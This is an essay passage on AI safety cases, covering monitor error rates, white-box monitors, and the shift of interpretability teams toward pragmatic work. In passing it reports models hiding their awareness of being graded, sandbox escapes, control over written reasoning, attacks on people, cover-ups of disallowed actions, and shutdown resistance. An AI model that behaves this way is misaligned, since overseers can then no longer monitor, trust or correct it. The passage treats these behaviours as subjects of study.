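Monitoring can limit how many failures do harm after release, but it can't show beforehand that a system is safe. Suppose the hospital's model fails once in 10,000 summaries, and a monitor catches 90% of the failures while wrongly flagging one good summary in 1,000. Over 10 million summaries, the monitor would catch about 900 failures, miss about 100, and wrongly flag about 10,000 good summaries.

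| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a wrong dose | 900 | 100 |
| Good summaries | about 10,000 | about 9,989,000 |

Pharmacists would have to review about 10,900 summaries to catch 900 errors, so about one alarm in 12 would be real. That workload is manageable for cutting wrong doses from 1,000 to 100, provided the 90% detection rate holds for the failures that actually occur. To check this, the hospital would have to sample unflagged summaries as well, since those would contain the 100 missed errors.

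Developers have relied a good deal on reading the reasoning that some models write before they answer, but this is becoming less dependable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In response, Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on white-box monitors, which read a model's internal activations.

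These monitors aren't ready to be relied on heavily. Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the update, relays Anthropic's view that current white-box methods are too unreliable to be a main line of defence. But the monitors can already catch some problems that other monitoring misses, which is enough to justify running them as a second check.

Component labels are of modest use here. Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text, without extra training or labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier is therefore usually the better choice for a developer who has examples of a harm. A labelled neuron is more attractive when the harm is new and nobody has collected examples.

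### What developers now use internals for

Developers already examine their models' internals before and after release, but the work that has informed them most directly did not sort heads or neurons into a few roles. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the best method was a steering vector derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Nanda and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of effort by the field.

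A company blog, Digital Applied (2026), summarises a related finding from the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. In coding environments where the model had good opportunities to game its grader, about 24% of training episodes showed signs that it knew it was being graded. The model almost never wrote this down, and the signs were visible only with interpretability tools. According to the blog, the awareness affected how the model presented its work, such as by hedging, but not the code itself.

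A developer writing a safety case can use that finding as evidence that scores from those environments may partly reflect the model's prediction of what a grader wants to see. The finding does not identify what each component does, and the developer would have the same reason for caution if it did.

The November 2026 system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also has a section on white-box work, which Mowshowitz's review discusses alongside sandbox escapes and the model's control over its written reasoning. Lindsey singles out the card's result on solving problems without writing out the reasoning. That result is a finding about the model's performance, not its parts, though it gives a reason to look inside the model.

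| Work | What the researchers read or changed | Component taxonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One direction in the activations | No |
| Grader awareness in Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Internal signs of a concept the model rarely wrote down | No |
| Audit for a hidden objective | Autoencoder features, together with behaviour and training data | No |
| Shone and Dunlap's audits | Single neurons, each with its own description | Partly, with no fixed set of roles |

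Specific components do matter in investigations of known misbehaviour. Lindsey mentions attacks by Claude models on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted or what in the context drove its decision. Sina adds that the team varies the context, samples the model again, and looks for the components involved, and that AI research agents have made some early progress in locating them. The investigators start from a fault and look for its causes, so they describe a component by the part it played in that fault.

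### Two teams change direction

Functional taxonomies belong to an older, more ambitious programme in which researchers hoped to divide a whole network into parts and explain how they produce its behaviour. Two of the leading teams have since moved away from this programme.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its change on 1 December 2025. Nanda and colleagues write that they were disappointed by their own and others' progress in ambitious reverse-engineering. Several of the problems they cite also affect role labels. Networks store features in superposition, self-repair makes the results of interventions harder to interpret, and the error in sparse autoencoders persists. Modern systems also sample long chains of reasoning and call outside tools, so an account of one pass through the network covers less of what they do.

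Other reasons were more hopeful. Models now do things worth studying directly, such as resisting shutdown, and researchers can plant faults so that they know the right answer. The Sonnet 4.5 work had succeeded with a very incomplete understanding of the model. The team therefore chooses "proxy tasks", measurable problems in today's models that stand in for a longer-term safety goal, and tries the simplest method first. They warn that people can overfit to proxy tasks too. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss strategic deception.

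Nanda was blunter in an interview with Wiblin. According to Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. Lindsey says the team historically aimed to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it has turned to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its reasons include the loss of monitorability, the growing number of incidents to investigate, and the need to anticipate how Anthropic's training will shape its models' alignment. The team will continue some basic science on how models think and generalise.

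These decisions are judgements about how researchers can best use the next year, made by people with unusually good access to large models and a strong interest in making the older programme work. A developer who expected a complete list of a model's components and their functions before the next release should take these judgements seriously, although they don't show that any particular label is wrong.

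### The case for continuing

Nanda and colleagues regard ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several. They accept that it might work with more time and investment, and they don't call for an end to it. Some of their critics think it deserves higher priority than they give it.

In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter objects that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity. The commenter argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that would pay off within ten years. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both can be right about the history of science. The first argument is a good reason for someone to fund long-term research, but it doesn't provide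 evidence for the hospital's safety case this year.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that interpretability methods need extra resources yet have to compete with black-box methods that don't, so the work that survives is whatever scores best on the metric, whether or not it produces understanding. This argument has some force for research funding, because a young method can lose to a mature one for years before it overtakes it. It has very little force for deployment, because a developer who has to choose between a resource-intensive inspection and a test that finds more faults with fewer resources should use the test.

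The best reason to continue is that testing has limits. Past a certain point, no practical number of trials can show that a failure is rare enough, and trials are less informative when the model recognises that it is being tested. A stronger guarantee requires reasoning about untested inputs, and *Evaluating Explanations* holds that proofs of performance generally need a causal account of the mechanism to give a useful bound. This is a reason to want explanations of how the parts work together that are detailed enough for a program to check. A list of named heads would be at most the beginning of such an explanation, and Gross and colleagues found the checking difficult even for transformers that only pick the largest number from a list.
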